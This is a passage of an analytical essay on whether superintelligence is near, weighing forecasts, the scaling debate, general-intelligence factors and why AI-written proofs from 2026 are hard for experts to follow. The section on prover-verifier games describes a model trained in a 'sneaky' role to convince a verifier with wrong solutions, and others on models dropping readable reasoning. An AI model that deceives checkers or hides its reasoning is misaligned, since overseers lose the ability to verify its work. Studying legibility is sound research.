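At about the same time, OpenAI was concluding that AI does improve with more input. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, describes this in *An Alien Mind*, an essay published on 6 September 2026, two days before the Navier–Stokes announcement. Around 2017, OpenAI's researchers saw consistent gains from scaling up several unrelated projects, including programs that learned by playing against themselves, robots, and language models. The company then looked for far more computing power than it had planned to use and concentrated on a few methods that could use it.

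Pachocki accepts that people have invented new algorithms since then, but he sees them mostly as "discoveries along the path of scaling", because researchers with more computing power tend to find more of them. He describes AI as "grown more than designed", meaning that developers repeat a simple optimisation step a vast number of times and nobody fully understands the overall behaviour of the system this produces.

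He forecasts that, if development continues on its current path, the systems of the next few years will probably bring "further capability jumps of equal or larger magnitude". He is comparing these jumps with the progress since mid-2023, when OpenAI first became confident that it could scale up the training of models that reason step by step. Three years later, such models can carry out research projects. He also expects AI to do more and more of its own development, and has "a strong expectation" that the present speed of progress could last until AI systems are improving themselves. This expectation rests on internal results, so outsiders can't check it.

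The mathematical results of 2026 make this forecast easier to believe. AI systems went from struggling with school competitions to writing proofs that specialists have trouble reading, with no obvious obstacle on the way. If work at the top of the human range required something that present methods lack, progress would probably have stalled below that level. The simplest guess is that the same methods will keep working.

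A researcher who had left a leading AI company told Field and colleagues something similar. The researcher said that people inside these companies remember how weak the systems were two and four years earlier, and that the objections raised then "just turned out to be false". That is a good reason to be suspicious of the next objection, but the next one could still be right. An obstacle that appears only above the human range would not have shown up yet.

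Mathematics may not be typical either. Pachocki says OpenAI could make its models better at mathematical research by concentrating on it, but has given priority to automating AI research and making AI safe. This supports the idea that the mathematical results come from general improvement, which should help in other fields too. But he also says current training improves easily measured abilities faster than hard-to-measure ones. Whether Lean accepts a proof is very easy to measure, so AI could be much further ahead in mathematics than in work where nobody can quickly tell a good answer from a bad one.

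In interviews by Field and colleagues, most researchers at leading AI companies thought that incremental improvements would be enough to automate AI research, while academics more often expected that it would take conceptual breakthroughs. The company researchers have seen more of the evidence, including systems that the public hasn't seen. But people who already believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join such companies, as some of the interviewees acknowledged. The comparison is rough, because it rests on only 25 interviewees, whose views Field and colleagues sorted into categories using Claude.

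Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, calls the idea that general superintelligence will soon follow automated AI research "almost the default story of AI progress". Reed thinks the story is wrong, but his description suggests that many people in the field believe it.

### Feats beyond comprehension

Field and colleagues also asked their interviewees which milestones would show that automated research was rapidly accelerating AI. One research scientist at a leading AI company, whom they call Participant 6, gave three:

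1. People can't understand how a model works at all.
2. The model stops using a chain of thought, the written reasoning that people can read, so that even if they know roughly how it works they can't see it reason.
3. The model achieves things "in ways that are simply beyond our comprehension".

Participant 6 meant the third milestone very strictly. The model would fail to explain itself even if it tried its best, just as nobody could get a ten-year-old to understand how a language model really works.

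The proofs of 2026 have not been shown to meet this standard. Mathematicians simplified the disproof of the unit-distance conjecture, and much of the difficulty with the Navier–Stokes paper comes from its poor explanations. Nobody has reported a case in which an AI system made its best effort to explain a proof and expert readers still could not understand it. Someone who thinks these proofs reach the third milestone is using a much weaker version of it.

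Participant 6 also didn't expect a sudden jump to superintelligence, and complained that people treat self-improving AI as all or nothing, as if nobody does it today and one day somebody will get it working, when the change looks "much more gradual". Participant 6 thought of automated research as something like an increase in the supply of labour. So the milestone is a sign of fast progress, but the researcher who proposed it didn't offer it as a sign that superintelligence is weeks away.

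### The claim that superintelligence is already here

The economics blogger Noah Smith thinks superintelligence already exists. He made the case in *Superintelligence is already here, today*, published on his blog Noahpinion in March 2026, before AI had produced any of the famous proofs. He argued that computers already had superhuman speed and memory before 2022, and that language models then added roughly human-level language, pattern recognition and handling of concepts. The combination can read a whole scientific literature in minutes, be an expert in every subject at once, and work on a theorem without getting tired. No human can do any of this, so Smith calls it superintelligence.

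He acknowledges that AI is still worse than people at some things, but replies that people are worse than animals at some things too. Chimpanzees have better short-term memories than humans, and his pet rabbit can distinguish sounds better than he can. Nobody concludes from this that humans aren't truly intelligent, and humans still took control of the planet.

Smith puts AI's "pure scientific reasoning ability" at the level of a fairly smart human and says AI is superintelligent because of its computer-like abilities. He thinks AI might never get much better than people at judgement or intuition, because humans may already be close to the best possible at those. His example is that Terence Tao seems superhuman when he talks about mathematics, but only like a fairly smart person when he talks about where to have lunch.

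A system like this is not a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition, because it doesn't greatly exceed people in virtually all domains. AI Myths' *Superintelligence is coming soon* explains that Bostrom meant general ability, since otherwise even a calculator would be a narrow kind of superintelligence. Smith's AI is much more general than a calculator, so it falls somewhere between a calculator and what Bostrom meant. Smith and Bostrom are therefore largely using the word for different things, and could agree about everything present systems can do but still disagree about whether superintelligence has arrived.

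In a later essay, written just after AI had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, Noahpinion goes further and calls it undeniable that AI is improving quickly in every area of cognitive ability. He writes that "AGI" or "ASI" (artificial superintelligence) "is certainly here", but he is struck by how little has changed, since most people still have the same jobs and productivity growth is decent but not amazing. He quotes the investor Clifford Sosin, who tells doubters to talk to Anthropic's Fable 5 for an hour, then to their ten smartest friends, and decide which is smarter. Sosin also thinks superintelligence has arrived, and that it "turned out to be kind of incremental". If both are right, the arrival of superintelligence in their sense gives little indication of how soon anything more dramatic will happen.

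### What they do not claim

None of these people argues that a proof experts can't follow must come from a superintelligence. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Smith made their arguments before the proofs existed, and Pachocki's doesn't rely on the proofs.

No one here claims that AI lacks only computing power. Pachocki comes closest, but he also says that AI is "not directly comparable to human intelligence" and that it is getting harder to know exactly how capable it is. He never uses the word "superintelligence" in the essay. The important point for him is that AI can become very useful or very dangerous by surpassing people at enough things, without surpassing them at everything. Smith says that to take control of the Earth, AI would still need permanent autonomy and long-term memory, highly capable robots, and full automation of the process that produces AI. He thinks that with these it could probably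 succeed today.

None of them treats the outcome as inevitable. Pachocki's forecast depends on development continuing as it is, and he hopes it won't. He thinks no company has solved alignment (getting AI to try to do the right thing) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and he wants companies to slow down voluntarily until they share safety standards.

### The premises

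The view that superintelligence is close combines these premises, though not every holder needs all of them:

1. People, animals and AI systems can be compared on something like a single scale of ability.
2. The human range covers only a small part of that scale. (Yudkowsky and Bostrom need this. The argument from evolution does not.)
3. AI moves along the scale at a steady or rising speed, and doesn't slow down when it reaches the best humans.
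4. Present systems are near or above the top of the human range in general, and not only in mathematics.
5. The methods that brought AI this far will keep working, so that no new kind of ability is necessary.
6. Computing power, and whatever else those methods need, will keep growing fast enough.
7. There is a lot of room above the best humans, and superintelligence begins near the bottom of it.
8. For the claim that superintelligence is already here, vastly greater speed, memory and breadth of knowledge are enough, even if judgement stays at the human level.

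## The view that the distance is long, or that there is no single distance

People who doubt that superintelligence is close usually give one of two reasons. The first is that AI still has a long way to go, because its most impressive work is in mathematics, where it has unusual advantages. The second is that minds can't be ranked on a single scale of ability, so there is no top for AI to be near. People often combine these reasons, but the second undermines the first, because without a single scale the distance can't be long or short.

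### Why mathematics suits AI

Mathematics is not a fair sample of intellectual work, mainly because mathematicians have Lean and most other researchers have nothing like it. A run of theorems is therefore weaker evidence of progress towards superintelligence, on either Bostrom's definition or the stricter one, than it would otherwise be.

With an automatic checker, a system can make many attempts and keep only what works. Suppose it tries a problem 10,000 times and succeeds once. A proof checker such as Lean would reject the 9,999 failures and leave the right answer. In a field without a checker, a reviewer who wrongly accepts one bad attempt in a hundred would end up with about 100 wrong answers alongside the right one, and running more agents would add more wrong answers.

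Mathematicians also write nearly everything down. Klainerman calls the famous open problems a setting "particularly favorable to AI" because people have already formulated the questions, developed the concepts and published many methods. He adds that even these texts leave out how anyone came to the ideas, and recalls Einstein's remark that words seemed to play no part in his thinking. This omission would seriously limit AI if it learned only from finished texts, but models also learn by trial and error, and a checker is a very good way to determine which trials worked.

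The pattern seems to hold outside mathematics too. Genewein and colleagues' list of recent feats includes AI systems converting a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and finding nearly a thousand security holes in Linux. Engineers can check such work by running the code. The one biomedical system on the list looks for new uses for existing drugs, and people still have to test the hypotheses it produces. The conditions that favour AI therefore extend beyond mathematics to other fields, including some of the work of building AI. The argument shows that the proofs are weak evidence about AI's ability in other fields, but not that AI must be weak in them.

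### What research needs besides proofs

People chose the questions behind all the famous theorems of 2026, in most cases decades ago. Klainerman thinks choosing the questions is the central part of mathematics. He accepts that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result is technically impressive, but says we learn little from it about real fluids, because the flows it constructs are highly unphysical and probably unstable. He would rather know whether fluids stay smooth from all starting conditions outside some exceptional set, and he thinks this question is still far beyond both people and AI.

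He also distinguishes settling a question from inventing the concepts that explain the answer. Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula of the usual kind solves equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois then explained why by connecting the solvability of an equation to the symmetries of its solutions. Mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's proof, but Galois's idea transformed algebra.

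Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, predicted in July that AI would be superhuman at mathematics within a few years, including at proposing conjectures and insightful definitions. Klainerman calls this prediction irresponsible. His main argument is that developers train AI to meet objectives they supply, and he asks what the objective would be for discovering calculus or quantum mechanics. But natural selection was not optimizing for calculus either, and it produced the people who invented it. Klainerman's stronger point is that the proofs do not yet show AI inventing such a theory.

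In most sciences, research needs experiments as well as thinking. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of Wired magazine, coined the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his site The Technium, he points out that cells grow at their own speed and that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. If a drug takes ten years to develop, with two spent thinking and eight on laboratory work and trials, making the thinking instantaneous would still leave eight years.

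Better thinking might also shorten those eight years by improving the choice of experiments, and Kelly agrees that simulations can narrow the options. But he argues that a simulation runs faster than the process it models only because it leaves something out, so somebody still has to test it against reality.

The time experiments take mostly limits how quickly a superintelligence could achieve things, not how soon one could exist. A system could be far better than any biologist at choosing experiments and still have to wait for the cells. The delay matters more under the stricter definition, which requires a superintelligence to do ten years of a large group's work in about one, because even a superintelligence couldn't fit eight years of trials into one year. Kelly also says that inventing better minds takes experiments. That could slow AI research too, although most of its experiments run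 on computers and get faster as computing power grows.

Researchers in most fields must also judge results without a checker. When Klainerman uses AI in his work, he repeatedly questions and corrects it, because a plausible answer may contain an error or fail to address the central difficulty. If AI needs an expert to do this, the expert's time limits how much AI can contribute.

These arguments are strong objections to inferring general superiority from proofs, but they don't show how far away superintelligence is. Nobody knows how hard it would be to train a system to choose good questions. It might take decades, or the ability might come with general improvement, as many others have.

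### Denying the scale

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) define intelligence in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information. They see no principled way to list the vast number of possible goals and environments or to decide how much each should count. Anyone can still add up an overall score, but someone else could weight the parts differently and get a very different, equally reasonable result.

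Suppose a scientist scores 50 out of 100 at proving theorems and 80 at running experiments, and an AI system scores 95 and 40. If the two skills count equally, the AI is slightly ahead, with an average of 67.5 against 65. If experiments count three times as much, the scientist is well ahead, with 72.5 against 53.75. The size of the gap, and whether the AI has already closed it, depend on how much each skill counts.

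Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and AI's "strange", because AI combines abilities in patterns that we don't see in people. They give the example of image-recognition programs, which can mislabel a picture after researchers alter it too slightly for people to notice. Some critics take this as proof that the programs never understood anything, but other researchers have found that the programs respond consistently to real features of the image that people can't see. People have blind spots too, such as optical illusions.

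People who hold this view conclude that neither a bizarre failure nor a triumph on one task shows whether a system has general intelligence. When a person proves a hard theorem, we can guess a good deal about what else that person can do, because we know what people are like. We can't make the same guess about AI.

They also predict that AI is much more likely to remain a mixture of superhuman strengths and odd weaknesses than to outperform people at virtually everything. This is less convincing, because a different design explains why AI would fail in unexpected places but not why developers couldn't fix the failures one at a time.

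Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, defended a similar view in a debate that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2022) published on his blog as *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*. Pinker argues that whether a strategy is intelligent depends on the goal and the environment. A basketball play can be clever if you want to win and stupid if you want to lose. So he thinks there are "as many intelligences as there are goals and environments", and he expects only "better and better gadgets". On this view, getting closer to one goal doesn't bring a system closer to the others, so the proofs are not a step toward superintelligence.

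Aaronson admitted he had no definition of superintelligence, but gave the example of an AI that says whatever Einstein would say, a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, he said, it would discover special relativity in hours. Pinker replied that Einstein was no genius about quantum physics or world politics. He also argued that speed helps little when the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity, and that knowing where to look is what matters. Aaronson called this a "switcheroo" because his imagined AI already had Einstein's talent for knowing where to look.

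If a computer can do what a brain does, Aaronson's example shows that something worth calling superintelligence is possible, but not how far away it is. He said that one could accept the example and still think that AI had come only 0.00001 per cent of the way, and he seems right about this.

Pinker's picture of intelligence as a set of separate gadgets has also held up poorly. He argued that nobody would want a driving program that was also a good babysitter, and he expected progress to come from work on one problem at a time. Since then, the most successful systems have been general models intended to do everything. This weakens his reason for expecting ability in one area to bring so little ability in others, though it doesn't refute his point that there is no single scale of intelligence.

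Kelly's essay is older than this debate and goes further. He says that "smarter than humans" is meaningless, and challenges anyone to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. Squirrels remember where they buried thousands of acorns, which people can't do. He also thinks every mind involves trade-offs, so a mind that does everything will always lose to specialists. If so, a general AI would remain behind in some field however long it improved. But trade-offs are tightest when resources are fixed, as they are inside a skull. An AI company can add more computers, and a general system can call on specialist programs when it needs them.

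*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes a more modest objection, which may be the most damaging to the phrase "small remaining gap". We might be able to rank AI systems without being able to say how far apart they are, just as the finishing order of a race doesn't tell you how many seconds separated the runners. Elo ratings, which chess players use, show the problem. If your chance of beating someone on a mathematics test rises from 50 to 73 to 88 per cent, your rating has risen by two equal steps, but your knowledge of mathematics may not have risen by equal amounts.

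### Comparing minds without a scale

The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied to Kelly in a 2019 article, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, that a system could be better than people at everything that matters. In the example above, if the AI scored 95 at theorems and 90 at experiments, it would be ahead of the scientist however the two were weighted. So the idea of superintelligence still makes sense without a single scale, although someone has to decide what counts as a domain in "virtually all domains". Without a scale, though, it is much harder to say how near a system is to superintelligence while it leads in some domains and trails in others.

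Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two of the co-authors of the Google DeepMind report by Genewein and colleagues, devised a formal scale in 2007. The Legg–Hutter score is a system's weighted average performance over every task that a computer could simulate. A task's complexity is the length of the shortest program that describes it, and each extra bit halves the task's weight, so simple tasks count most.

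This only partly answers the complaint that nobody can choose the weights. The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, so the weights are still somewhat arbitrary, and no computer can calculate the score exactly. Simple tasks also may not be the ones people care about. Genewein and colleagues say they don't use the score literally, and they accept that real systems' abilities may be jagged compared with people's.

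### General ability in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this with a single number called g, the weighted total of test scores that captures as much of the difference between people as possible. According to Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), g typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variance in scores. Sets of tests that different researchers built independently give nearly the same g, with correlations above 0.95, and g predicts job performance, education and health.

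The writer Sarah Constantin raised a problem for anyone who thinks general intelligence is meaningless, and especially for Pinker, who accepts g as a measure of differences between people. If g measures something real, she asked, why can't we extend it beyond the cleverest human? Aaronson's post *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* relays her question.

Pinker answered that g is like an overall rating for cars. Cars with better engines often have better sound systems too, but this doesn't tell you how an engine works or how to build a supercar. He added that by the 1970s a few lines of code could beat any person at remembering strings of digits, a task in many IQ tests, and nobody thought such programs were geniuses.

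Pinker is right that g doesn't obviously carry over to machines. It is based on correlations among the test scores of people, whose brains share a design, and a program can have one ability without the others. Researchers also disagree about whether g causes those correlations. Krakauer describes theories in which the scores correlate because the tests draw on overlapping sets of many smaller processes. Still, g shows that a single scale can be useful for one kind of mind, which counts against Kelly's strongest claim, but a scale that covers both people and AI needs separate evidence.

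### General ability in AI

That evidence might come from benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that benchmarks tend to rank models in much the same order. The median rank correlation between two benchmarks is 0.73, and still 0.68 when they come from different categories, such as mathematics and coding.

When tests correlate strongly, one factor explains most of the variation. If every pair of K tests has the same correlation r, the largest factor accounts for (1 + (K − 1)r)/K of the variance. Four tests with correlations of 0.9 give 92.5 per cent. Researchers have got various figures from real scores:

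- Epoch AI attributes about half of the variance to one factor in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which uses a wide range of benchmarks.
- *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) gives 75 per cent for 156 models on ten benchmarks.
- Krakauer gets 92 per cent for eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64 per cent for four models released from September 2024 onwards, after developers had begun to build models specialised in reasoning.

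Krakauer interprets the fall as a sign that models are becoming more specialised, but stresses that his results are provisional. The last group has only four models, so the fall could easily be due to chance. Studies also disagree on the number of factors, and the *ADELE technical blog* mentions one that found three.

AI appears to have a stronger general factor than people do, partly because the comparisons mix old models with new ones. Among children aged five to fifteen, vocabulary, height and running speed are correlated because all three increase with age, but a large vocabulary doesn't make anyone run faster. Similarly, models from 2025 beat models from 2019 on almost any test. Epoch AI warns that a wide spread of release dates raises the correlations between test scores.

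Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers improve each one because customers want them all.

The second-largest factor in Epoch AI's data, which Epoch AI named "Claudiness", gives slight support to the contingent world. It separates out models that are good at carrying out tasks on a computer but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics, and the highest scorers are all versions of Claude. Claude has since done much of the technical work on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so its weakness in mathematics didn't last. The scores alone don't show whether that is because Anthropic worked on mathematics or because Claude improved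 generally.

The proofs imply different things in the two worlds. In the deep world, a leap in mathematics is a sign that other abilities are rising too. In the contingent world, each of the other abilities rises only while someone pays for it, although enough money could still close the gaps.

The correlations do refute the idea that AI's abilities are unrelated to one another. But benchmarks, like mathematics, have the advantage that someone can check the answers, so the general factor is little evidence of how well AI can choose questions or judge unclear results.

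### Dangerous without being ahead everywhere

Russell's main reply to Kelly uses the same example as Noah Smith, that chimpanzees have better short-term memory than people. Russell says that if Kelly were right, people would not be smarter than chimpanzees, yet chimpanzees survive only because people allow it. AGI Friday's *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* makes the same point and adds that the ability to reshape the world is what matters.

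This reply works well against the conclusion that there is nothing to worry about, since AI could be very dangerous without surpassing people at everything, as Pachocki also argues. But it doesn't show that superintelligence is near, because the danger no longer depends on superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, which means exceeding people at virtually everything. The question becomes which abilities would be enough to cause the danger, and that is also hard to agree on.

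AI could also transform the economy without gaining any new abilities. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task will fall by at least a factor of four each year, even if investment slows. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Almost anyone could then afford an effort on the scale of the Navier–Stokes proof. They add that many tasks might still need people, and that these would slow everything else down, increasing the pressure to automate those tasks.

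## What it shows when people cannot follow a result

When an AI system solves a problem that experts have failed to solve for decades, that is good evidence of its ability. People who infer that superintelligence is close also take the experts' failure to follow the solution as a sign that the system is more intelligent than they are. This isn't a strong sign, because a proof can be hard to follow for other reasons: it may be very long, nobody may have rewarded its author for clarity, the author may have searched in unlikely places, or a huge amount of labour may have gone into it.

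### Length and labour

OpenAI's Lean code for the Navier–Stokes proof has 616,000 lines. At one line a minute, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, reading it would take a little over five years. Nobody would really read the code this way, but the estimate shows that experts could fail to finish it in a few months even if they were no less intelligent than whatever wrote it.

Reading time also depends on how concisely the author writes. At the same speed, Alpöge's original code for the Riemann hypothesis would take about 142 years to read, and the shortened version 158 working days.

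The complaints about OpenAI's 166-page paper are mostly about its organisation. Its length doesn't explain why it is so hard, since a specialist could spend a whole day on each page and finish within a year.

The proof also took an enormous amount of work. Ten thousand agents worked for 88 hours, a total of 880,000 agent-hours, which would take one person 440 years at 2,000 hours a year. An agent-hour isn't equivalent to an hour of a mathematician's time, because each agent produced about 148,000 tokens an hour, far faster than anyone writes, and many of those tokens probably went on failed attempts. Still, if 440 competent mathematicians spent a year on one problem and handed over all their notes, no single reader could follow the notes, and nobody would conclude that the mathematicians were geniuses.

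Noam Brown estimated that the number of agents mattered much less than the ability of the underlying model, which counts against this explanation. And if labour on this scale regularly achieved what large groups of experts could not, the whole system might be a collective superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, even if no single agent thought more deeply than a good mathematician.

### Training that rewards correct answers

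Gamburd points out that nothing in these systems' training favours readable proofs. The reward depends only on whether the checker accepts the proof. This is partly a guess for OpenAI's new model, but an older experiment shows what such training can do.

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics and rewarded it only for correct final answers. It became much more accurate. Its solutions grew longer because it began to solve each question in several ways, and they later became largely unintelligible, even though the answers were still right. Human contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. They could reliably judge solutions from before the training, but they were slower and less accurate with later ones, especially on questions the model often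 got wrong.

These were problems for schoolchildren, so the contractors could presumably have solved most of them. They struggled because of how the model wrote, not because the ideas were too hard. They might have done much better with ten minutes instead of forty-five seconds, but a few weeks is also very little time for a 166-page proof.

Kirchner and colleagues then also tried to train for readability. A much smaller model, the verifier, learned to judge whether solutions were correct. They rewarded the large model for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions when it played a "helpful" role and with wrong ones when it played a "sneaky" role. They repeated this for several rounds, each time training a new verifier on a wider mixture of solutions. By the end, the contractors could judge the helpful solutions as well as they had judged the originals, and the model was much more accurate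 than at the start.

The model trained to be both correct and easy to check was still less accurate than the one trained only to be correct. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax", and Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put it at 20 percentage points (60 per cent accuracy against 80). Kim and Lee suspected that the loss came from making one model do two jobs. If so, it supports the inference from unreadable research to superintelligence less than it seems to, even though the most capable version of the model was also the hardest to read. They trained one model to solve the problems and a second to rewrite its solutions in a form that a small verifier could check. The solver got 57.0 per cent of the test questions right before translation and 56.9 per cent after it. Their version of the single-model method got 22.3 per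 cent.

This was a small experiment with old models. Kim and Lee noticed that the translated solutions became shorter and better structured, but they didn't test whether people found them easier to follow. Still, if finding an answer and explaining it are separate tasks, an unreadable first version is weak evidence about whether a readable one is possible.

Some evidence does link greater ability with reasoning that is harder to follow. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected about 84,000 reasoning traces from 12 models. A trace is the working that a model writes out before its answer. They gave weaker models the beginning of each trace and measured how often this led them to the right answer. The more accurate a model was, the less its traces tended to help, with a correlation of −0.39, or −0.37 after allowing for length.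 The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked 11th out of 12 in how much its traces helped. Perhaps strong models leave out steps that they don't need, as experts do when talking to beginners.

But the correlation is weak, and Kimi-K2-Thinking, which had the third-highest accuracy, wrote the most helpful traces. The study also used small language models as readers, and they may not get stuck where people do. So, at least among these 12 models, those with harder-to-follow traces are only slightly more likely to be capable, which is much too weak a link to support the inference.

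### Searching where others did not look

Timothy Gowers, one of the nine mathematicians who analysed the disproof of the unit-distance conjecture, has suggested a way to measure how hard a proof is to find. In the commentary published with Alon and colleagues' version of the proof, he imagines giving experts the shortest list of hints that would let them reconstruct the argument. If that list takes k bits to write down, an expert without it could in principle try all 2^k possible lists. Gowers therefore measures the difficulty as roughly 2^k + t, where t is the time it takes to finish the proof with the hints. He adds that a short hint should count for more if it is very surprising.

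Suppose that testing one list of yes-or-no hints takes an hour. In 880,000 agent-hours, OpenAI's agents could try all 524,288 possible lists of 19 hints. A mathematician working alone for five years, or about 10,000 hours, could try every list of 13 hints. The agents could therefore handle lists six hints longer, and ten times as many agents would add only about three more hints.

Blind search is very powerful for proofs that need few hints but useless for those that need many. If a proof needs 100 yes-or-no hints, they can be combined in about 10^30 ways, far too many for any computer to try. But a mathematician who could tell after each hint whether it was right would need at most 200 tries. Much of what people call mathematical insight may be this ability to recognise a promising path early.

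Gowers thinks the disproof of the unit-distance conjecture needed only a short list of hints. The first is to look for a counterexample. The second, equally general, would lead an expert from Erdős's grid to other number systems. The third, suggested by Will Sawin, is to try a sequence of number systems of increasing dimension while keeping the primes small. Gowers suspects that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof of a related Erdős conjecture, about the number of different distances between points, would have needed a much longer list. He says he is "speculating wildly", and he also bets that AI's progress in mathematics is not about to level off.

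The other mathematicians gave reasons why people had missed the answer:

- Sawin explained that if you replace Erdős's grid with any one fixed number system, you get the same bound that Erdős got. Nothing suggests that a sequence of systems would do better.
- Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample himself. He had thought of letting the dimension grow, but such constructions take a long time and often fail. He thinks AI may have an edge because it can "play for longer and in more treacherous waters" without getting overwhelmed.
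- Thomas Bloom listed four things that had to be true of the same good mathematician: spending a lot of time on the problem, trying seriously to disprove the conjecture, believing that other number systems were worth exploring, and knowing the relevant number theory. If each were true of one mathematician in ten, independently of the others, only one in 10,000 would meet all four conditions.

Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, believes that a group with the right expertise would have found the counterexample in about the time the nine spent studying the AI's solution. But nobody had a reason to assemble such a group. Nobody can test her claim now, and Tsimerman warns that a finished proof always looks more obvious than it was.

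Arul Shankar was more impressed. He read the model's reasoning and saw that it had spent most of its effort looking for a counterexample, which he attributed to some combination of good intuition, willingness to try long shots and a preference for constructions. He concluded that current models can have "original ingenious ideas". He could judge this only because he understood the proof. An unreadable proof may contain equally good ideas, but until somebody finds them, it is weaker evidence of originality.

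Search also makes it hard to tell how much better the newest models are. In The Intrinsic Perspective's *Dumbo Could Already Fly*, the neuroscientist and writer Erik Hoel objects that OpenAI never showed that its earlier models would have failed on the same problem with the same amount of search. The mathematician Xiao Ma got ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which was already on sale, to reproduce the disproof by telling it that a disproof existed, asking for a few profound ideas, and then asking it to develop one.

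In Gowers's terms, Ma gave the model the first hint, which was valuable because almost everybody believed the conjecture. Noam Brown replied that the new model makes such discoveries easier. Hoel thinks that not needing one hint is a modest improvement for the money.

Hoel is right that this comparison is necessary, and nobody has reported one for the Navier–Stokes proof. But his objection weakens claims about how fast AI is improving more than claims about how capable it is. If the older model could have found the disproof without help, AI had reached that level before anyone noticed.

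The number of failures matters too. Daniel Litt, also one of the nine, observes that the best autonomous AI mathematics has come from going through lists of problems and solving some of them. Wood adds that a successful result doesn't show how many times AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. Solving three famous problems out of three is much more impressive than solving three out of a thousand, even if the proofs are equally hard to follow.

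### Obscure work by people and simple programs

Mathematicians have struggled to follow some proofs written by other people since long before AI could write proofs.

Mathematicians usually define a group, a basic structure in algebra, with several axioms. In the 1990s, William McCune used a computer program to prove that one axiom is enough. The proof is only thirty lines long, but the mathematician Akshay Venkatesh, whom Gamburd cites, says that people cannot follow any two consecutive lines. The logician John Robinson had explained why in 1965. Steps in a proof had traditionally been small enough for a person to grasp "in a single intellectual act", but a computer doesn't need them to be small. McCune's program could do almost nothing except search for proofs by fixed rules, so it was not more intelligent than the mathematicians who could not follow its proof.

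People understood the strategy for proving the four-colour theorem because they had devised it, and the computer did the tedious part. Wolfgang Haken told a 1978 congress in Helsinki that the computer could print the full proof, perhaps on 30,000 pages, but asked who wanted to see it.

The classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the building blocks of finite groups, is almost entirely human work. About a hundred mathematicians wrote the proof over several decades, in hundreds of articles that fill more than 10,000 pages. Moradifam (2026), in *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI*, notes that mathematicians use the theorem even though they don't expect any one person to hold the whole proof in mind. Each part had an author who understood it, so a community can produce a proof that no member can follow from beginning to end. He thinks people may come to accept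 AI's proofs in a similar way.

Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University is the best-known case of a single human author whose work other experts can't follow. In 2012 he posted four papers, about 500 pages altogether, in which he claimed to prove the abc conjecture, which concerns the prime factors of two whole numbers and their sum. Very few people could understand the theory he had invented for the proof. In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week with him and reported that a crucial step was unjustified. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood him. A journal published the papers in 2021, but most number theorists still don't accept the proof.

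Mochizuki's papers show that experts can spend years failing to follow another human's argument, and that they can't tell from this failure whether he is a genius or mistaken. Unlike his argument, which no computer has checked, the AI proofs of 2026 have been checked in Lean. This rules out mistakes, but not the other explanations for why the proofs are hard to follow.

### Whether people can catch up

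If a result is hard to follow only because of its length or style, people should be able to understand it eventually. Terence Tao calls turning a correct proof into one that people understand "proof digestion". Mathematicians did this for the unit-distance disproof within weeks. According to Moradifam, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and another system, Aristotle, produced a Lean proof that settled Erdős problem 728 in early 2026, and the mathematician Sothanaphan then translated the code into a readable argument. These proofs were fairly small, though, and digesting the Riemann proof will take much longer.

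Chess gives a more direct test, because everyone agrees that the programs are far better than people. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to extract new ideas from DeepMind's AlphaZero and teach them to grandmasters. They worked in stages:

1. They searched AlphaZero's internal activity for patterns, which they call concepts, that accompany particular plans.
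2. They kept the concepts that another program could learn and use to choose better moves.
3. They discarded concepts that contained nothing beyond what human games already show.
4. They turned the rest into chess puzzles and gave them to four leading grandmasters, who then studied AlphaZero's solutions.

All four grandmasters became better at finding AlphaZero's moves. In one position, most players would capture with a rook and keep attacking, while AlphaZero pulls its queen back to regroup on the other side of the board. Their comments suggested that they understood and appreciated plans like this.

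Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero contains chess knowledge that people didn't have but can grasp. Their study shows that a system can be superhuman while many of its ideas are within human reach. It can't show that everything in AlphaZero is teachable, because it tested only four players and the researchers had already removed any concept that another program couldn't learn. They also point out that a program can be superhuman through computing power alone, and they credit early chess programs' strength to the huge number of variations those programs could examine.

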